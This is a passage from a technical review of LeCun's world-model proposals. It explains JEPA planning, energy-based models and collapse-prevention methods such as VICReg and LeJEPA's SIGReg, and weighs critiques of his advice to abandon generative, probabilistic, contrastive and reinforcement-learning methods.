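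He does suggest how a planner could pass subgoals down once the world model has several levels. The top level predicts in large steps and leaves out detail. The planner uses it to find a series of coarse states that leads to the goal, and these states become targets for the level below. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, implements a version of this with joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that predict the representation of one input from that of another. In a maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, planning with one level succeeded 18% of the time, while planning with three levels succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs.

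This is good evidence that subgoals help, but the system sets them at fixed intervals, whether or not anything important happens then, rather than choosing them as a person would. Each level's steps are twice as long as those of the level below. Somebody also has to supply the final goal as an image. *FF-JEPA* (2026) needs no goal image because it trains a separate network to predict the next subgoal, but that network learns from successful demonstrations.

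Progress on the configurator's other jobs is also partial. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, used a written description of the task to control what the encoder extracts from an image. They tested the system by adding up to eight distractors, moving objects that looked like the one the agent had to track or control. With eight distractors, their system kept 83.8% of its original success rate, while the comparison systems kept 42.0%. Part of the advantage may come from the training data, which paired each cluttered image with a clean version. People still wrote the task descriptions, and the system did not look for subgoals.

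The actor's search also proved difficult in practice. LeCun had warned that gradients may fail when a small change in an action has an abrupt effect, as at a fork in the road, and that the actor would then need another method, such as searching a tree of choices. Uncertainty makes the search larger. If a latent variable has two possible values at each step, a single plan has about a million possible futures after twenty steps, so the actor can only sample some of them.

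*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient search in hierarchical JEPAs took up about 97% of the running time on long tasks, and that an episode could take a minute and a half on a powerful chip. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, gradient search found plans with a lower predicted final cost than those from a trained network (16.9 against 73.7), but it succeeded less often (in 42% of trials against 48%). Li and colleagues suggest that the search can exploit errors in the world model, finding actions that work only in the simulation.

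Their remedy resembles LeCun's idea of training a policy from plans. They trained networks on both predicted costs and recorded demonstrations to propose several plans at once, then used the world model to pick the best. This made long tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster and raised success by up to 33 percentage points. Most plans are still checked with the world model before the agent acts, so the result is stronger support for using a learned policy as a starting point than for acting on one directly.

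The planner also needs a suitable cost to minimise. Many JEPA planners use the distance between the representation of the predicted state and that of a goal image. Sommer and Schilling (2026) proved in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that accurate prediction doesn't make this distance meaningful. If a representation has two coordinates, stretching one tenfold and adjusting the predictor to match leaves every prediction equally accurate but can reverse which of two goals is closer. Distance can also mislead when a wall separates the robot from a nearby goal, since the robot may have to take a long detour.

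Sommer and Schilling therefore trained a critic to estimate how many steps remained. They tested it in a world of two rooms joined by a doorway. In the 100-step version of the task, a standard planner that samples thousands of plans succeeded 13.3% of the time using distance and 73.0% using the critic. But with a different world model, the critic made no real difference (52.0% without it and 49.3% with it). When they also replaced the planner with a network that had learned to improve plans from the critic's gradients, success reached 99.3% and 94.0% on the two models. The network needed 9 simulations per decision instead of 9,000. They applied the critic only to the final predicted state, whereas LeCun's formula adds the critic's output at every step, which could count the same future cost more than once. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) instead combines the distance at the end with a learned cost for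 the whole predicted path.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study co-authored by LeCun, compared ways of training the representation itself. One encoder was trained so that the distance between two states reflected the number of steps between them. On one version of a task that involved getting past a wall, planning with this encoder succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 55% for an encoder trained by prediction and 61% for one trained on both objectives. The environments were simple and had no randomness, and the researchers expect prediction to be more useful where outcomes vary. Even so, these results and those of Sommer and Schilling suggest that the critic is essential to the design, and that planning requires more of a representation than predictability.

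LeCun describes the short-term memory as "somewhat fuzzy" and warns that it may be difficult to make one that supports complex planning. The critic also depends on this memory. To learn that a window left open on Monday leads to a wet carpet on Thursday, the agent must still have a record of Monday and must pair it with Thursday's cost rather than one of the thousands in between. In the simplest version of the training rule, someone has to choose the delay δ, and LeCun gives no method for choosing it.

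## Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's planner depends on a world model. A model that predicts video has to output one picture even when many could come next, so LeCun starts from an easier task, in which the machine judges whether one video clip could follow another.

An energy-based model uses a function F(x, y) that gives a low score, called the energy, when x and y are compatible and a higher score when they are not. Here x is what the machine has observed, such as a video clip, and y is what it hasn't, such as the next few seconds. Many continuations can have low energy at once. The scores don't have to add up to one as probabilities do, so the model never has to list every possible video.

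A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is an energy-based model that compares representations. One encoder turns x into Enc(x), and a second, which may be a different network, turns y into Enc(y). A predictor then estimates Enc(y) from Enc(x) with the help of a latent variable z. The energy is the prediction error:

E(x, y, z) = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z))

D is a measure of distance, such as the squared difference. The machine can't observe z, so it looks for the value that fits best. F(x, y) is therefore the lowest value of E(x, y, z) over all z.

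### The car at a fork

In LeCun's example, x shows a car approaching a fork in the road and y shows the same car a few seconds later. If the encoder ignores the roadside trees, videos that differ only in how the leaves move have the same representation and the same energy.

The choice of branch is also unpredictable, but a driver behind the car needs to know about it. The encoder therefore keeps that information, and the latent variable selects the branch, with z = 0 for left and z = 1 for right.

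Suppose the representation is the car's sideways position, about −10 metres on the left branch and +10 on the right. The predictor outputs −10 when z is 0 and +10 when z is 1. If the car ends up at −9, the squared error is 1 for z = 0 and 361 for z = 1. The energy is the smaller of the two, 1. A car at +9 also has an energy of 1. A car that drives straight into the trees, ending at 0, has an energy of 100 for either value of z. Without a latent variable, the predictor would minimise its average squared error by predicting 0, and the crash would have the lowest energy. The same averaging blurred the video predictions of Mathieu and colleagues.

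The latent variable must not carry too much information. If z contained as many numbers as Enc(y), the predictor could copy z to its output without using the road. Then for any future, even the crash, some value of z would give a perfect prediction and zero energy. LeCun suggests limiting z to a few possible values or a few dimensions, making most of its entries zero, or adding noise to it. For example, with a single yes-or-no variable, at most two predictions can have zero energy.

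### Looking further ahead with less detail

How much detail an encoder should drop depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. A driver who knows what they will do with the wheel and pedals can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds. Over half an hour, traffic and red lights make the exact path unpredictable, but the driver can still say roughly when the car will arrive.

LeCun's hierarchical JEPA stacks one JEPA on another. The lower one encodes observations in some detail and predicts short steps. The upper one encodes the lower one's representations more abstractly and predicts longer steps. At the upper level, a latent variable might select one of several routes across town, while at the lower level, one might represent whether the car ahead will brake. Zhang and colleagues built a system of this type in 2026.

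LeCun hopes that such a system would discover basic concepts in order. If it has to predict the representation of a scene from one viewpoint given another, encoding depth would help, because depth is the simplest explanation of how the view changes. Knowing depth makes it easier to find objects, since the parts of a rigid object move together. Object permanence, gravity and momentum might follow. This is a hypothesis. The training objective doesn't include any of these concepts explicitly.

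Some important things are also hard to predict. The colour of a traffic light a minute from now may be almost as hard to predict as the leaves, so an encoder trained to produce predictable representations might drop both. LeCun suggests adding output networks to predict variables relevant to the task, which would push the encoder to keep them, but somebody would have to choose those variables in advance.

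### Collapse and VICReg

A network that predicts pixels has fixed targets, but a JEPA learns the encoder that produces its targets, so it can make the task trivial. Suppose the encoder outputs (5, 5) for every input and the predictor always outputs (5, 5) too. The prediction error is always (5 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² = 0, even though the network has learned nothing about the inputs. This failure is called collapse. In a partial collapse, the representations still vary but use only some of their dimensions.

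Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also training the model to assign higher energy to mismatched pairs. LeCun expects this to require far too many pairs when representations are large. He prefers to keep the representations informative by adding terms to the training objective.

His main example in 2022 was a method that Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) introduced in *VICReg*. It makes two views of each image by cropping it at random and distorting the colours, then encodes a batch of such pairs. Z is the batch of vectors from the first views and Z′ the batch from the second. The objective has three terms:

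Loss = 25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

- The prediction term s is the average squared distance between the two vectors for the same image. In this simple version there is no predictor, and each vector serves as the prediction of the other.
- The variance term v is the average, over the dimensions, of max(0, 1 − √(Var + 0.0001)), where Var is the variance of that dimension across the batch. It penalises any dimension whose standard deviation falls below 1.
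- The covariance term c adds up the squared covariances between different dimensions and divides by the number of dimensions. It penalises dimensions that repeat each other.

For the constant encoder, s and c are zero, but Var is also zero, so v = 1 − √0.0001 = 0.99 for each batch, and the loss is 25 × (0.99 + 0.99) = 49.5. The table compares this encoder with two others on a batch of four images, assuming that each encoder gives both views of an image the same vector.

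| Vectors for the four images | Prediction | Variance | Covariance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5) | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second encoder has partly collapsed, because the second number in each of its vectors repeats the first. The third encoder gives every image a different vector and incurs no penalty.

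Bardes and colleagues found that without the square root in the variance term, the gradient almost vanishes when the vectors are nearly identical, so training does little to reverse a collapse.

The team tested the variance and covariance terms on ImageNet with a linear probe, which means freezing the encoder and training only a linear classifier on its output. With neither term, the network collapsed. The classifier was right 57.5% of the time with the variance term alone and 68.6% with both. Longer training raised this to 73.2%, compared with 76.5% for the same type of network trained on labels from the start. During training, an extra network expanded each representation into a vector of 8,192 numbers, and the loss applied to that vector. The team discarded the extra network afterward.

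### Slowly updated targets: I-JEPA and V-JEPA

The first well-known JEPAs for images and video used a different defence against collapse. They had two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the first copy, which encodes x, in the usual way. The second copy encodes the target y, and its parameters slowly follow those of the first:

new target parameter = m × old target parameter + (1 − m) × current parameter of the first copy

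The number m is slightly below 1. If m is 0.99 and a parameter is 2 in the target encoder and 3 in the other encoder, the target encoder's parameter moves to 2.01. Training therefore can't make the task easier by changing the target encoder directly.

This doesn't remove the trivial solution, since two constant encoders would still give zero error. Bardes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no clear understanding of why such methods don't collapse to this solution. When they added their variance term to BYOL, an earlier method with a slowly updated encoder, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.2%. They suggested that BYOL might have been collapsing very slowly.

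*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, introduced I-JEPA, the image version. The system divides a picture into small patches and picks four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the picture. It then picks a much larger context block and removes any part that overlaps with a target. The first encoder receives only what remains. The target encoder receives the whole picture, and the system takes the four targets' representations from its output. The predictor receives each target's position and estimates its representation. The loss is the average squared distance between the estimated representations and those from the target encoder.

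The choice of blocks made a large difference. In a test with labels for only 1% of ImageNet, a smaller I-JEPA scored 54.2% with this scheme and 17.6% when it predicted randomly scattered patches instead.

With all the labels, a large I-JEPA reached 79.3% on the linear probe after 300 passes through the data. A masked autoencoder of the same size, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches, reached 77.2% after 1,600 passes. Training I-JEPA took less than 72 hours on 16 chips.

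The team also trained I-JEPA to predict pixels instead of representations. Its score with 1% of the labels fell from 66.9% to 40.7%, even though the pixel version trained for longer. This is good evidence that I-JEPA needs representations as its targets, but pixel prediction in general is not as weak as this result suggests. When the researchers could also adjust the encoder, a masked autoencoder with the same type of encoder scored 67.1% with 1% of the labels, against 69.4% for I-JEPA. A larger masked autoencoder counted objects in simple scenes better than I-JEPA (90.5% against 86.7%), so some of the detail that I-JEPA discards may be useful.

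*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which applies the same idea to video. *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) describes its setup and compares it with other video models. Each input has 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. The system divides it into 1,568 blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides a large share of them. It then predicts the representations of the full video, using the absolute difference between the predicted and target representations as the loss. The two versions in the comparison had about 300 million and 600 million parameters and were trained on a mixture of instructional videos and clips of human actions. A successor, V-JEPA 2, later served as the basis for robot planning.

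In both systems, z only describes what is missing, such as the position of a hidden block. The model is given this value, so neither system tests the part of LeCun's proposal where the model must infer an unknown, like the car's choice of branch. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds a latent variable that the model draws at random, and shows that its objective reduces to I-JEPA's when the randomness shrinks to zero and the penalty on the latent variable is removed.

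### LeJEPA and its Gaussian target

By 2025, developers were combining several safeguards against collapse, each with settings that needed careful tuning. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) proposed replacing these safeguards with a single term in the training objective. They argued that if nobody knows what the representations will be used for, they should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points that forms the same bell curve in every direction.

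The argument for making the cloud equally wide in every direction concerns linear probes, which fit a linear function to the data. When the data are noisy, the uncertainty in the function's coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the dimensions. If two dimensions each have a variance of 1, the sum is 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the sum is about 10.5, so the coefficients are about five times as uncertain. The case for a bell curve comes from a separate proof about methods that classify an input by looking at similar examples. Both arguments concern performance when the task is unknown, but an uneven cloud may be better for a particular task.

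SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation) is the term that pushes the representations towards this shape. Comparing two distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg tests one direction at a time. It draws about a thousand random directions, projects the batch onto each, and checks whether the resulting numbers follow a bell curve. If the projections onto every possible direction follow a bell curve, the whole distribution must be Gaussian. SIGReg draws new directions at every training step, so it covers many more over time.

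To compare the numbers x₁, …, xₙ from one direction with a bell curve, SIGReg uses their characteristic function, φ(t), which is the average of e^(itx) over the batch. For a standard bell curve this function is e^(−t²/2). The penalty is

n ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where the weight w(t) makes large values of t count for little. If a collapsed encoder outputs zero for everything, φ(t) is 1 for every t. At t = 2 the bell curve's value is about 0.14, so the gap is 0.86 and the encoder pays a penalty.

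LeJEPA's full objective is (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg, with a recommended λ of 0.05. The prediction error measures how far each view's representation is from the average representation of the larger views of the same image. LeJEPA needs neither a predictor nor a slowly updated encoder. If SIGReg checked only the mean and standard deviation in each direction, the method would become equivalent to VICReg as the number of directions grew. The full test is stricter. For example, points arranged in an X can have the right variances and no correlation, and so satisfy VICReg's criteria, but SIGReg can detect that they don't form a round cloud.

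With a large encoder, LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet, about the same as I-JEPA's 79.3%. Its main advantage was ease of use. Balestriero and LeCun trained about 50 different networks on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and all scored between 91.5% and 95%. The training loss also tracked accuracy closely, with a rank correlation of about 85%, so developers could compare models without labels.

Later work found that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) searched for partly collapsed batches that would pass SIGReg's test. Each batch had 256 vectors of 64 dimensions. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Testing more directions didn't help detect the collapse, but using larger batches did. These batches were built to fool the test, but the representations of trained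 LeJEPA encoders also used far fewer dimensions than were available.

Yu, Hu and Xu (2026) found in *QQWorld* that SIGReg pulls only weakly on distant outliers. Its pull is strongest about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre and falls to about 1% of that maximum at five. They also found that 31.5% of the representations in LeWorldModel, a JEPA for control tasks that uses SIGReg, lay beyond a radius that only 10% should exceed. Matching the sorted values directly to those of a bell curve reduced that share to 12.3% and improved average planning success.

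Das and Chaudhari also dispute the Gaussian target. In a perfect Gaussian cloud, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the prediction term favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, and those vectors tend to point between categories. Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg controls length and direction separately and lets them depend on each other. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. This suggests that a perfect Gaussian is not the best target for natural images. However, SIGReg still protects against complete collapse, because the constant encoder fails its test.

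### What the May 2026 theorem proves

A representation can avoid collapse and help classify pictures without matching the state of the world. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA's objective forces the representation to match that state.

Suppose the state of the world is a vector w of N hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints. A camera turns w into a picture, and the encoder turns the picture into a representation h(w). The theorem gives conditions under which h(w) must equal Qw, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The representation would then contain all the hidden variables and preserve the distances between states, though each of its numbers might mix several variables.

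The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The hidden variables are independent of each other, and each follows a standard bell curve.
- The two views in a training pair come from states w and w′ with w′ = ρw + √(1 − ρ²) η. Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the states are.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.
- Training has found the best possible solution, with SIGReg's target fully met.

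Under these conditions the average prediction error can't be lower than 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that value only if h(w) = Qw.

Distorted versions of a variable are harder to predict than the variable itself. If a hidden variable has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between the two views, a purely quadratic feature of it has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and a purely cubic one has 0.9³ = 0.729. For features with a variance of 1, the prediction error is 2 × (1 − correlation), which is 0.20 for the variable itself, 0.38 for the quadratic feature and 0.54 for the cubic one. Any encoder can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, and every part except the linear one raises the error. Training can't determine the rotation of the representation, because rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape.

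Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, taking some standard background results as given. They also proved a version of their result for imperfect training. If the prediction error exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariances miss their targets by ε, the average squared error in recovering the hidden variables is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11.

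The main theorem needs only uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, so it supports VICReg as much as SIGReg. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, both methods recovered more than 99.9% of the variance. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) concludes that this kind of recovery is no reason to prefer SIGReg.

The assumption about the world is harder to avoid. A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee this recovery. Klindt and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-joint arm. The encoder recovered up to 95% of the variance when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% when they used recordings of an agent trained to reach targets with the same arm. An agent with a goal visits some positions far more often than others,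 and its recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions. The team therefore recommends collecting data through near-random exploration. That is awkward for LeCun's plan for machines to learn mostly by watching, because much of the available video shows people and animals pursuing goals.

Joint angles also wrap around, so 359 degrees is next to 0, and a Gaussian can't represent this. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian's special status doesn't extend to all such variables, and argues that the target distribution should match the geometry of the hidden variables.

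The last theorem shows that planning with the learned representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables if h(w) = Qw and rotation doesn't change the costs. Distance to a goal state is a suitable cost, because rotating both states doesn't change the distance between them. The theorem assumes that the agent can already predict the effects of its actions, which it doesn't learn from LeJEPA's objective.

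Many of the intrinsic costs in LeCun's 2022 design depend on specific variables, as a robot's aversion to a low battery depends on the battery level. After a rotation, the first number in the representation might be 0.6 times the battery level plus 0.8 times the height of the arm. A cost based only on this number couldn't distinguish a full battery from a raised arm. The designers could find the right combination from examples with known battery levels, but the theorem doesn't provide it. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each hidden variable separately, up to order and sign, which would make such costs easier to write.

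## What LeCun says to abandon, and the replies

LeCun argues for predicting representations and also advises other researchers to abandon four popular kinds of method. He listed the four, with a replacement for each, in the slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk he gave at MIT in July 2023.

| Abandon | Use instead |
|---|---|
| Generative models | Joint-embedding architectures, which compare or predict representations |
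| Probabilistic models | Energy-based models |
| Contrastive methods | Regularised methods, such as VICReg |
| Reinforcement learning | Model-predictive control |

LeCun would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic "when planning doesn't yield the predicted outcome". He repeated his list of what to abandon at Harvard in March 2024, in another talk called *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024).

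In 2006, LeCun had already rejected half of what he now says to abandon. In a talk called *Towards Human-Level AI*, he gave a "Speculation Alert" and then named methods that he thought would never produce a machine as intelligent as a rat. They included "purely generative methods" and "fully probabilistic methods", the latter because, he said, nobody can normalise complicated distributions in high dimensions. He also ruled out purely supervised, purely unsupervised and purely discriminative methods. But he listed RL among the things an intelligent machine would need.

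LeCun went back and forth on generative models after that. In 2019 he proposed latent variables to fix blurry video. In *Energy-Based Learning* (May 2021), he still suggested learning world models with variational autoencoders, which compress their input into a short, noisy code and reconstruct the input from it. In the same slides, he called contrastive joint embedding "too expensive". In *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence* (July 2022), he urged a physics summer school to give up generative and probabilistic models, and to give up supervised learning and RL "as much as possible". In the third lecture of that series, he also called contrastive methods "doomed".

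The earliest known report of all four recommendations together is about his talk at NeurIPS late that year. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*, he told critics that the advice was for researchers working towards common sense and reasoning, and that people interested in applications could keep using generative models.

### Generative models

LeCun argues that a generative model of video wastes capacity on details that can't be predicted from the current frame. In a keynote at the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, reported in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he gave the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frames depend on whether somebody walks in or the light changes. In a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said that using generative networks for tasks such as predicting the next video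 frame "has been a complete failure."

A network that must reconstruct its observations could waste its capacity on noise. Suppose each observation combines a steady signal with a variance of 1 and random flicker with a variance of 100, and the network can store only one number. To reconstruct the observation, it will store the flicker, because that leaves an error of 1 instead of 100. If it must instead predict its own next representation while keeping that representation varied, it does best to store the signal, because the flicker can't be predicted.

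In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) tested this idea in a simulated "noisy TV" system. The distractors ruined the representations of models trained to reconstruct their input, while two versions of JEPA filtered the distractors out. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that predicting representations was more robust when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. Their theory implies that discarding detail helps only up to a point, because a representation with many dimensions takes more data to learn, but one with few dimensions misses some of the effects of an action.

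The best evidence against LeCun's broader claim is that diffusion models generate sharp and varied images. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), LeCun asked whether generative architectures could be trained on continuous data and answered "NO!!!", which is too strong. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network trained on squared error estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one.

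The pixel will be either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If its noisy value is 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is 0.55, which is close to mid-grey. The model moves only part of the way towards this estimate. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.2, a value of 0.7 gives an estimate of 0.99, because a black pixel would rarely look that bright. A different random start could end near 0. Each run produces one sharp outcome and repeated runs produce different ones, so squared error no longer implies a blurred result.

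LeCun knew that generative models could make good pictures. His Harvard slides included Emu, Meta's own image generator, and the statement that generative architectures "DO NOT Work for Images". That statement is consistent with including Emu only if "work" means learning useful representations. He had made that distinction in 2021, when he said that GANs made nice images but had not been successful at learning representations. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it depends on the argument about wasted capacity, since the argument about blur no longer holds.

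In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) defend generation as part of a world model's purpose, which they take to be simulating every possibility an agent could act on. They propose a model that predicts at several levels of abstraction, using both continuous and discrete representations, but is still trained generatively. *PAN* (2025), which develops this proposal, restates their case against training on representations alone, which it says can collapse, can discard important information, and depends on fragile regularisers. It also cites their theorem that a model that reconstructs observations well must predict representations well, but not the reverse.

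The first half of the theorem applies, for example, to an encoder that never magnifies a difference by more than a factor L. An error of e in the pixels then causes an error of at most L × e in the representation. A collapsed encoder illustrates the second half, because it gives every input the same representation, which is perfectly predictable but can't be used to reconstruct the input.

However, the theorem helps only when the pixel error is small, and LeCun argues that it can't be small in an unpredictable scene. If the leaves contribute 99 units of unavoidable error and the car contributes 1, a bound based on the total guarantees very little about the car. The other criticisms are stronger. Das and Chaudhari showed that partly collapsed representations can pass SIGReg's test, and a masked autoencoder counted objects better than I-JEPA. The evidence supports LeCun's preference for predicting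 representations in noisy scenes, but not his advice to abandon generative models.

### Probabilistic models

An energy function can be turned into a probability distribution with the formula

p(y | x) = e^(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ e^(−βF(x, y′)) dy′

where β is a positive constant. The integral covers every possible y′, so that the probabilities add up to one. For the small video frame described earlier, with about 1.6 million bits, there are about 2 to the power of 1.6 million possibilities. Maximum-likelihood training lowers the energy of the real continuation and raises the average energy of continuations drawn from the model. Computing that average exactly is as hopeless as computing the integral, so researchers have to approximate it.

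LeCun's second objection to probabilistic models would apply even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a robot's hand always rests exactly on a table in the training data. A bell curve for the hand's height, centred on the tabletop, has a peak density of about 4 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 40 if it is 0.01. Maximum likelihood therefore favours an ever narrower curve, and the energy turns into what LeCun calls an infinitely deep and narrow canyon. Planning by gradients needs a smooth energy, so the designer has to add a term to keep it smooth, which led LeCun to ask, "But then, why use a probabilistic model?"

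These objections apply to some probabilistic models more than others. LeCun describes probabilistic models as a special case of energy-based ones, and some avoid the integral. A language model normalises only over its vocabulary, one token at a time. A normalising flow, which LeCun counts among the acceptable architectures, transforms a simple distribution through an invertible network, so its probabilities add up to one by construction. A JEPA can't easily give a probability for each video frame, because many frames share a representation, but a planner that works with representations doesn't need those probabilities.

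A planner does need to know how likely different outcomes are. Suppose a person walking towards a robot has a 99% chance of passing on the robot's left and a 1% chance of passing on its right, and the planner assigns a cost of 100 to a collision. Moving right has an expected cost of 1, while moving left has an expected cost of 99. If an energy function gives low values to both outcomes, the planner can't use it to decide which way to move. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either, since the worst-case cost is 100 whichever way the robot moves.

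LeCun's slides allow planning with average costs as well as worst cases. In the 2021 version, the planner draws the latent variable z with probability proportional to e^(−R(z)), where R is a penalty on z. If R is 0 for "left" and 4.6 for "right", the probabilities are about 99% and 1%. This brings normalised probabilities back into the design, but z is small enough that the normalising sum is easy to compute.

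Huang's variational JEPA (VJEPA) goes further by predicting a distribution over future representations. An ordinary JEPA trained on squared error already has a probabilistic reading. For a bell curve centred on the prediction ŝ,

−log p(s) = (s − ŝ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

If σ is fixed, minimising squared error is the same as maximising likelihood. The ordinary JEPA therefore behaves like a probabilistic model that is equally uncertain about every prediction. VJEPA represents the uncertainty explicitly, so a planner can sample several possible futures. An extension multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one that represents a goal or a physical constraint.

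Huang proves that such representations can contain enough information for optimal control without reconstructing pixels. The experimental support is much weaker, since the noisy-TV system is a toy with linear dynamics. The shape of the distribution also matters. At LeCun's fork in the road, a single bell curve would be wide, which correctly signals uncertainty, but its peak would still be among the trees. A robot that has to weigh a likely outcome against an unlikely one still needs probabilities of some kind, so LeCun's advice, though sensible for distributions over pixels, is poor for a planner.

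### Contrastive methods

LeCun objects to contrastive methods because high-dimensional spaces have too many places where the energy could be wrongly low. Checking ten positions along each dimension takes 100 points in two dimensions and 10²⁵⁶ in 256. If training had to raise the energy at each point separately, the number of mismatched examples needed would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of comparisons in VICReg's covariance term grows much more slowly. With 8,192 dimensions, the term compares about 34 million pairs of dimensions, which a computer can handle.

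The exponential figure is a worst case. Raising the energy of one mismatch also raises it for similar ones, and training needs to correct only the mismatches to which the network would otherwise give low energy. Finding these still takes a lot of computation, and LeCun lists the search for hard examples among the method's practical problems. He puts the method's limit at about 200 to 256 dimensions. In the image networks on his 2021 slides, however, the contrastive loss compares vectors of that size, while the encoder's output, which the classifier uses, has 2,048 dimensions.

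Contrastive methods, which LeCun wants researchers to abandon, also have a good record. His own slides list successful image systems, including SimCLR and MoCo, and the speech system wav2vec 2.0. After training on 960 hours of unlabelled speech, wav2vec 2.0 needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to match the error rate that the best previous system had reached with 100 hours. LeCun also classifies BERT, one of the greatest successes of self-supervised learning, as contrastive, because it is trained to restore damaged text.

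Regularisation did better than contrastive training in a small planning comparison by Destrade and colleagues. They trained one encoder contrastively, treating successive states as matches and random pairs as mismatches. In a version of their wall task with large steps, planning with this encoder succeeded 59% of the time, against 89% for a JEPA with VICReg-style variance and covariance terms. In random mazes the rates were closer, at 50% and 54% respectively. A JEPA with a slowly updated target encoder did worse than the contrastive encoder on both tasks, at 43% and 4%. So avoiding mismatched examples isn't enough, and the choice of method for preventing collapse matters at least as much.

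### Reinforcement learning

LeCun's main complaint about RL is that it takes too many trials. Offline RL avoids new trials by learning from recorded behaviour, so comparing it with planning shows whether planning has any advantage besides needing fewer trials.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, compares model-free methods with planning. The agents learn from recordings of states and actions without rewards, and later have to carry out tasks they weren't told about during training. The team's own method learns a model that predicts representations, then uses it to plan. A workshop version, *Stress-Testing Offline Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Sobal and colleagues, 2025), reports that model-free methods excelled with plenty of good data, while planning did better when the layout of the environment varied, when data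 was scarce, or when the agent had to combine parts of several poor recordings.

In the last case, a world model helps by combining recordings. Suppose one recording goes from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the bedroom. A model that has learned the effect of each action can simulate the whole trip from the kitchen to the bedroom, although no recording contains it. This supports LeCun's claim that models help agents adapt, but the experiments covered only deterministic environments. Model-free methods also performed strongly on good data, which is a reason not to abandon them everywhere. The physicist Kyle Cranmer took a similar middle position in 2022. He said he was a fan of generative and probabilistic methods but agreed with LeCun that RL needs world models.

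The planning study by Destrade and colleagues then put RL back into the JEPA itself. Their encoder learns a value function, an estimate of how costly it will be to reach a goal g from a state s:

V(s, g) = −‖Enc(s) − Enc(g)‖

The team used implicit Q-learning, an offline RL method, to train this distance to reflect the number of steps to the goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the goal, so the value of a state should be about −1 plus the slightly discounted value of the next state. Training penalises the encoder much more for underestimating a value than for overestimating it.

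For example, suppose one recorded route from a state reaches the goal in 5 steps and another takes 15. Ordinary averaging gives a value of −10. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the best value is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−15) = −6, ignoring the discount. The planner learns a distance close to that of the better route. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that this optimistic bias can lead to bad plans in an unpredictable environment, where the short route may have depended on luck.

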